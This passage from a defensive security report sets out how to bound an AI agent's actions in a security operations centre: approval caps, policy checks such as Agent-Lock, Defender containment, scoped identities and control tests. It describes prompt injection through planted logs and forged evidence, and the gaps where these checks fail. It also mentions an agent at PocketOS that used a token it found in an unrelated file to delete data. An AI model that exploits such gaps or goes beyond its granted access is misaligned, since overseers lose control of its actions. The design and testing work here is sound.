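The cap saves the most time, but the company needs its list of accounts that run programs before it can use the cap. The second change saves less time than it seems to, because analysts will have to block some addresses themselves when an intruder doesn't use a domain name.

Grouping requests cuts the time spent on each file collection from three minutes to two, but one mistaken approval then exposes several machines. An attacker can also hide a false request among genuine ones. The form should let the analyst refuse one machine without refusing the whole group, and no group should contain a Tier-0 asset.

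Grouping approval requests by incident is better than grouping them by type of action, because the analyst can then see the combined effect of the steps. Some evidence suggests that people examine a whole plan more closely than a single request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about quality rather than safety.

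During a large attack, the company can't avoid approving requests in groups. In the earlier example of ransomware on 200 laptops, an analyst would need nearly ten hours to approve the 195 isolations beyond the cap one at a time. The analyst should check a few of the machines to confirm that the attack is real, then approve the rest together. An attacker might also cause many requests on purpose to wear the approver down, so a sudden increase in requests should set off an alarm.

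### Which rows approval protects

Approval works best where requests are rare and the approver can check a simple fact with someone or something the attacker doesn't control.

| Permission | What the approver can check | How well approval protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate ordinary servers | The server's owner can say what depends on it | Well |
| Read and delete mail | The analyst chooses the affected mailboxes | Well, while the group stays small |
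| Disable accounts | The employee or their manager can confirm the activity | Well for a few a day; a cap is better for ordinary accounts in large numbers |
| Collect files and memory | Which machine, but not what the files contain | Partly; the limit of one machine does more |
| Block addresses | The protected list, but rarely every site at the address | Partly; an expiry time does more |
| Add exclusions and change detection rules | The wording of the change, but not what an intruder could hide behind it | Poorly |

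The company should tighten the last row. An analyst can judge an exclusion for one known program on one machine. The agent should never be able to exclude a whole folder on every machine or switch off a rule that protects a Tier-0 server, because a plausible complaint about false alarms would be enough to persuade an analyst to approve either.

Human approval would add little protection for the permissions the company has already refused. In particular, nobody should approve an agent's request for more permissions based on the agent's own explanation. Approval is also impractical for closing alerts, because 1,000 decisions a day would take 50 hours of review.

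## Can security tools enforce the matrix, and how is it kept accurate?

Under the example company's matrix, the agent may isolate an ordinary laptop but may never release a device. Microsoft's Machine.Isolate permission covers both operations, so the company can't enforce that row by granting or withholding the permission. The row on disabling accounts has the same problem, because User.EnableDisableAccount.All would also let the agent re-enable an intruder's account. Neither permission can include a limit of five laptops per incident or a list of protected servers.

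### Why rows and permissions don't match

Most cloud services use a standard called OAuth to grant programs access. An OAuth scope names a type of operation but not the particular target a task calls for. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes can't solve this. If Microsoft split Machine.Isolate into separate permissions for isolating and releasing machines, a company could enforce "never release", but it still couldn't limit the agent to ordinary laptops, because only its own records show which laptops are ordinary.

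A single permission can also reach a very large number of operations. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's published table of 919 Graph permissions and the endpoints each one reaches, where an endpoint is an address to which a program sends one kind of request. A program that has to list and create permission grants can use either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or a narrower permission that reaches 11. Microsoft puts both at level 4, the top of its privilege scale. That rating is reasonable because either one lets a program grant permissions, but it doesn't show how much more of the directory the first one reaches.

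Sometimes no set of permissions is clearly the smallest. To manage application registrations, a program can use one permission that reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something, or a pair that reaches 297, only 20 of which do. A team would choose the pair if it mainly fears damage, but might not if it is more worried about disclosure. Xu found no single smallest choice for about 30% of the Graph tasks tested, but those tasks were generated from Microsoft's table, so the share may differ for a real SOC agent's work.

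Xu also asked six leading models to choose among permissions that were each sufficient for the task, and told them to grant as little extra authority as possible. The models nearly always avoided needlessly broad permissions, but in about a quarter of decisions they did not choose the option with the fewest endpoints. A person should therefore choose the agent's permissions, comparing the alternatives side by side.

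Depending on how a tool carries out an action, the action may need permissions from a second row of the matrix. The security company Expel offers to disable accounts automatically for customers through Defender for Endpoint, and one of the steps uploads a PowerShell script to the product's library. An agent that disabled accounts this way would need part of the remote-command access that the example company refuses. Expel recommends a different method for customers whose accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud.

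Approval settings can be just as misleading. Few products can hold one operation for approval while letting another run. Microsoft's setup guide notes that Defender's automatic attack disruption acts without approval even at the "semi" automation level, whose description says all remediation actions on a device require approval. An administrator relying on that description might reasonably record the level as "approval-only". Microsoft also sells a service in which its own experts respond to incidents for a customer. It says customers can't choose which actions the experts may take and can only exclude particular devices and users.

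### Rating the whole permission, or adding a check

If a tool can't grant two operations separately, the simplest solution is to rate the whole permission by its worst operation. Machine.Isolate would then become "never granted", because it includes releasing an intruder's machine from isolation. This rule is easy to enforce and does little harm when the agent rarely needs the permission. Losing Machine.Isolate would be a serious loss, because the agent could no longer contain an intruder within seconds.

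The alternative is a policy check, a separate program between the agent and the tool. The check holds the tool's token, and the agent can only send requests to the check. When the agent requests to isolate a laptop, the check confirms that the operation is isolation and not release, looks up the device in the company's asset list, and counts how many devices the agent has already isolated. It then sends the command to the tool, refers the request to a person, or rejects it.

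A policy check works only if the agent has no other route to the tool. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so a policy check would not have prevented the deletion. The check is also a valuable target because anyone who steals its token can isolate all 5,400 machines. The company should treat the server that runs the check as a Tier-0 asset.

OpenAI's guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A limit inside the EDR product would restrict both the agent and a thief with the token, even if the policy check were faulty. The company should therefore use the product's limits wherever they exist and the policy check for the rest.

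Caps are often part of that remainder. *SafeHarness* (2026) enforces them by giving the agent a separate signed token for each tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of successful calls. If the system detects an attack, it first disables destructive tools and then, at the next level, tools that use the network. A SOC would need to change that second step, because an agent that loses its network tools during an attack can't isolate anything.

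Another design restricts the form of a request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, the agent picks from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies only the target. Other software checks the target's format and builds the command from a template, so the agent never writes commands.

The designers ran three simulated attacks with 54 alerts, and the agent proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the address behind a password-guessing attack. One was to stop a malicious program, but it named the wrong target in a format that the software would have rejected. The other four were to block an address when the expected response was to disable a stolen account. All 41 waited for approval and none ran, so the test doesn't show how the system behaves when it carries out an action.

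The last four actions also show the limit of checking only a request's format. The requests would pass, because blocking an address is on the list and the address was valid, but the intruder could have signed in again from somewhere else. A request to block the company's own DNS server would pass too. Catching that request requires looking up what the address belongs to.

### How Agent-Lock checks a request

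Addington's Agent-Lock is a policy check designed for SOC agents, and it uses that kind of knowledge. It refuses anything its rules don't allow. A request goes through these steps:

1. Agent-Lock cleans the log entry before the agent reads it. It removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction, and labels each field with its source.
2. The agent fills in a structured request with the action, the target, the reason, the evidence and a plan for undoing the action. Agent-Lock rejects a request in the wrong format.
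3. Agent-Lock compares the request with the company's records of its assets, accounts, maintenance windows and approved changes. It also checks whether the evidence comes from a source it trusts enough.
4. It checks the request against the agent's recent actions. The agent has a quota of disruptive actions for each period, and more than three medium-risk actions within a minute send the request to a person.
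5. It predicts whether the action would cut the SOC off from its monitoring or identity systems, and blocks the action if so.

The fifth step deals with actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. An agent might isolate one log collector on Monday and the other on Tuesday, well within its quota, and leave the SOC with no logs. The rule on connections would stop the second isolation if Agent-Lock has an accurate map of which systems depend on which.

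The trust in the third step changes with experience. If *t* is a source's trust between 0 and 1, and *η* sets how fast it changes, then after each incident:

new *t* = (1 − *η*) × *t* + *η* × *result*

The result is 1 if the evidence proved sound and 0 if it didn't. With *η* at 0.1, one bad result lowers a trust of 0.90 to 0.81, and a second lowers it to about 0.73. If the company requires at least 0.80, an attacker could use the source twice before Agent-Lock stopped accepting it. A log that has been right for months is at its most trusted when somebody first forges an entry in it, so this step gives little protection against planted evidence from a source with a good record.

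The printed sample code has a related weakness. It reads the source of the evidence from the agent's own request, so a manipulated agent could name a more trusted source than the real one. A working version should look up the original log entry instead.

### The Tier-0 guarantee

Addington proves that if an attacker manipulates at most one log entry in a decision, no action that Agent-Lock allows can disrupt a Tier-0 asset. This holds because Agent-Lock blocks every disruptive action whose target is on the Tier-0 list, without consulting the logs. A forged log can change what the agent requests but not which assets are on the list.

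This argument hardly depends on the limit of one log entry, since even a thousand forged entries couldn't change the asset list. It depends much more on the other assumptions, which are that the attacker cannot alter Agent-Lock or the asset list, that every Tier-0 asset has the right label, and that the tools do exactly what the command describes, with no side effects.

The last two can easily fail. If two domain controllers run as virtual machines on a Hyper-V host that the asset list labels as an ordinary server, isolating the host cuts off both controllers, even though the agent never named them. The rule on monitoring and identity systems might catch this, but only if the dependency map shows where the virtual machines run.

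Labels also go out of date. In Addington's design, Agent-Lock copies the asset list every hour and may keep using a stored label for another hour. If an administrator turns a file server into a domain controller and updates the list at once, Agent-Lock could still treat the machine as an ordinary server for almost two hours. If the administrator forgets to update the list, the error lasts until somebody notices.

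The sample rules are also narrower than the guarantee. They stop the agent from shutting down or isolating a Tier-0 asset, while the guarantee also covers revoking users and changing access rules. A company that copied the sample rules without extending them wouldn't get the protection the proof describes.

### What the experiment measured

Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. The cases came from Bot-IoT, a public collection of network traffic, and were rewritten to look like SOC records. Twenty were real threats and 15 were unusual but harmless events. The other 15 were traps, ten with planted instructions and five with forged logs that implicated the company's own systems. The unguarded agent was GPT-4 with no checks.

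| | Unguarded agent | Format checks only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on a harmless event | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action on a trap | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Format checks alone made little difference. On the traps, the gap between 22% and 18% is about three runs out of 75. Agent-Lock prevented every wrong action but also refused 6% of the correct responses to real threats. It added an average of 54 milliseconds to each decision, compared with GPT-4's processing time of two to five seconds.

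The true rate of wrong actions could be above zero even though the 75 runs produced none. A system with a 4% failure rate would get through 75 independent runs without a failure about one time in 20. The runs also weren't fully independent, because each trap appeared five times. If the five runs of each trap always gave the same result, the test would amount to 15 trials, and even an 18% failure rate could plausibly produce no failures. The evidence for the Tier-0 block is stronger because the block follows from a fixed rule, so the uncertainty is mostly about the other targets.

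In another test, Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, and eight of the ten injections succeeded. This suggests that the check stops most planted instructions, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the main result. If eight injections got past the remaining checks, an agent with no checks should have failed on at least eight of the 15 traps, or 53%. It failed in only 22% of runs, and Addington doesn't explain the difference.

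The experiment tested only the checks on single requests, not the quotas over time or the rule that keeps monitoring and identity systems reachable. Addington also leaves tests with real incidents, a second dataset, long series of actions and out-of-date asset records to future work, and acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap. Nobody has yet measured how much work it takes to write the rules and keep them current, which would probably decide whether most companies could use such a system.

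The experiment also left out log cleaning, but the constrained-action system's own evaluation tested it by putting a filter in front of the model. The filter caught 94.5% of 200 hostile texts embedded in log formats and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. A request that passed every stage took about 14 seconds instead of a third of a second, which is acceptable for an agent that waits for approval anyway. But the company can't rely on cleaning alone, because 11 of the 200 hostile texts got through.

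### Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender

Agent-Lock is a prototype, but Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is deployed. This system, which disabled every account in the test network described earlier, also has to act quickly without breaking anything important. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them.

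Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher, measured on real customer data. At 99%, a company with 200 containments a year would see about two wrong ones. The figure reflects ordinary attacks and false alarms, not planted evidence.

Microsoft describes an incident at the direct-selling company QNET in which Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. Deciding what to do took 102 of those seconds. This response would be fast enough for an average intrusion but not for the fastest on record. It is also a single success that Microsoft chose to publish. Defender releases automatically isolated devices after a set time, so a mistaken isolation ends even if nobody notices it.

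Customers can restrict the system in several ways, and each has a gap that a matrix should record.

| Control | What it prevents | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a user | Attack disruption disabling that account | The exclusion may not cover the customer's own detection rules |
| Exclude a group of devices | Automatic containment of those devices | Defender also stops investigating them automatically |
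| Exclude an address | Automatic containment of that address | Another machine may get the address later |
| Narrower containment | Full isolation of a critical server | Defender has to identify the server's role correctly |
| Selective response actions | Chosen remote actions on a Tier-0 system | The customer can't change the choice after deployment |

The first gap is that exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, according to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*. A company could exclude its two emergency accounts from attack disruption and still lose access to them because of a rule that one of its own analysts wrote.

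Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* generally advises against exclusions, because the system won't automatically contain an attacker who takes over an excluded account or device. The example company has good reason to exclude its emergency accounts and the few computers it would need for recovery. A single executive's complaint about an interruption is a much weaker reason to exclude all the executives' laptops.

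For critical servers, the narrower containment described earlier for domain controllers is better than exclusion. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, also announced it for DNS servers and servers that assign network addresses. Previously, defenders had to either leave the attacker connected to these servers or cause an outage, and narrower containment often avoids both.

Selective response actions, a Defender feature still in preview, come closest to enforcing a "never granted" row inside the tool. When a company installs Defender on a Tier-0 server, it chooses which remote actions the server will accept. Microsoft says this prevents disruption by accounts that are compromised or have too many rights, so it should stop both the agent and a thief who has the policy check's token. The company can't change the choice afterwards, which protects well against an intruder, but it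 should first consider carefully whether its analysts will ever need to isolate a domain controller.

### Separate identities

The company already divides the agent's permissions between a reading account and an acting account. It should also give each workflow its own identity. The agent that removes phishing messages needs access to mailboxes, but the agent that contains infected laptops doesn't. If both workflows used the same account, an instruction planted in a log entry could make the containment workflow read mail.

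Every workflow can use the same model, but the model must not be able to choose which identity it uses, and it should not be able to gain a permission by passing a task to another agent. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one resource. A credential copied from a finished phishing investigation would then no longer work.

Separate identities also make the logs more useful. If the phishing account isolates a laptop, something is wrong, and a simple rule can raise an alarm whether or not the isolation was sensible.

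### Expiry and review

Each row needs an owner and an expiry date. When a "held" row expires without renewal, the sensible fallback is to require approval until the owner has reviewed the agent's recent record. Requiring approval to close alerts would create 50 hours of review a day, so when that row expires, the agent should instead stop closing alerts and leave them in the queue.

Some changes should reopen a row before its date:

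- **The company replaces the model.** The agent earned the right to isolate laptops alone during a good quarter with the old model, and the new one may make different mistakes. Fifty correct isolations in a row would still be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6%, so the company should keep the caps however well the trial goes.
- **A vendor updates the tool.** OpenAI warns that a connection that is read-only today may gain the ability to write after an update. A policy check that accepts only listed operations blocks the new one until the row's owner has reviewed it.
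- **Somebody changes other automation.** Microsoft's setup guide for attack disruption gives the example of a job that makes sure all active employees have working accounts. It could switch an account back on while an attack is under way, and the row for disabling accounts would then overstate what the agent can achieve.

The policy check's own rules need the same care. Addington suggests that a second person review each change and that the team replay past incidents through the new rules before using them. The log should include the rule version used for each decision. Emergency rules should expire, because exceptions added during an incident are easy to forget.

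### Comparing the matrix with the tools

The permissions in the tools gradually stop matching the matrix, even when nobody plans a change. Once a month, somebody at the example company should export a list of what each agent account can do, including rights it inherits through groups, and compare it with the matrix. The comparison will show any access beyond what the matrix allows and any limits in the matrix that the tools don't enforce.

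An agent's access can grow while its permission stays the same, so this comparison has to cover more than permission names. The company lets its agent clean up to 40 mailboxes at a time by adding them to a security group. If nobody empties the group between phishing campaigns, the agent may be able to read 240 mailboxes after six campaigns. The monthly check should therefore count the members of the group and confirm that the protected lists still contain the right machines.

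A second comparison uses the logs. If they show that the agent isolated 21 laptops in a day, the cap of 20 has failed, even if the settings page shows the correct limit.

### Rehearsing the reversal

Several rows depend on how quickly the company can undo a mistake. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release contained devices and re-enable accounts from Defender's Action center. Having that option doesn't establish how long a bulk release takes, or whether it works for laptops that connect through a VPN.

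The company could isolate 50 laptops on a quiet afternoon, with their users' agreement, and release them together. Sending the releases takes about two minutes at Microsoft's hourly limit on commands. If five fail to reconnect, the company should plan for the slower case worked out earlier, in which technicians release a tenth of the machines by hand. The staff should send the releases at least once from an emergency account on one of the protected computers, because those may be all they have in a real outage.

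The rehearsal should also include shutting down the agent. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Stopping the agent may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token may not stop work already under way. The company should measure how long a token keeps working after it is revoked. If it works for another hour, a thief could isolate up to 1,500 more machines after the company thought it had closed the account.

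### One test for each decision

A setting that looks right may still not work, so the company needs to try what each decision is supposed to prevent. It should do this in a test environment, with spare laptops and invented accounts.

| Decision | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The agent requests six isolations at once in a single incident, then restarts and requests another | Five go ahead, the others go to a person, and the restart doesn't reset the count |
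| Approval-only | An analyst approves disabling one account, and a tester changes the target before the command runs | The check refuses the command and asks for a new approval |
| Never granted | A tester uses the agent's own credential, without the agent, to request a wipe of a spare laptop | The device management system refuses, and an alert reaches the SOC |

The last test uses the credential directly because an agent that declines a tester's request to wipe a laptop might still have permission to do it, and a thief or a more persuasive attacker could use that permission. The tool itself has to reject the request. Where the company uses a policy check, the tester should also confirm that the EDR product doesn't accept the agent's credential at all.

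In the first test, the tester should request all six isolations at once, because a check that counts only completed isolations might count zero for each request and allow all six. The tester should also open several incidents to confirm that the daily cap of 20 applies across them.

A pass in the test environment is good evidence only if production has the same settings, so the monthly comparison should cover both. The company should repeat the tests after every change to the tools or the policy check. If a test fails, it should withdraw the permission until somebody fixes the control. If nobody can fix the control, the company should change the row to show what the tool really allows and decide again whether the agent may have the permission.
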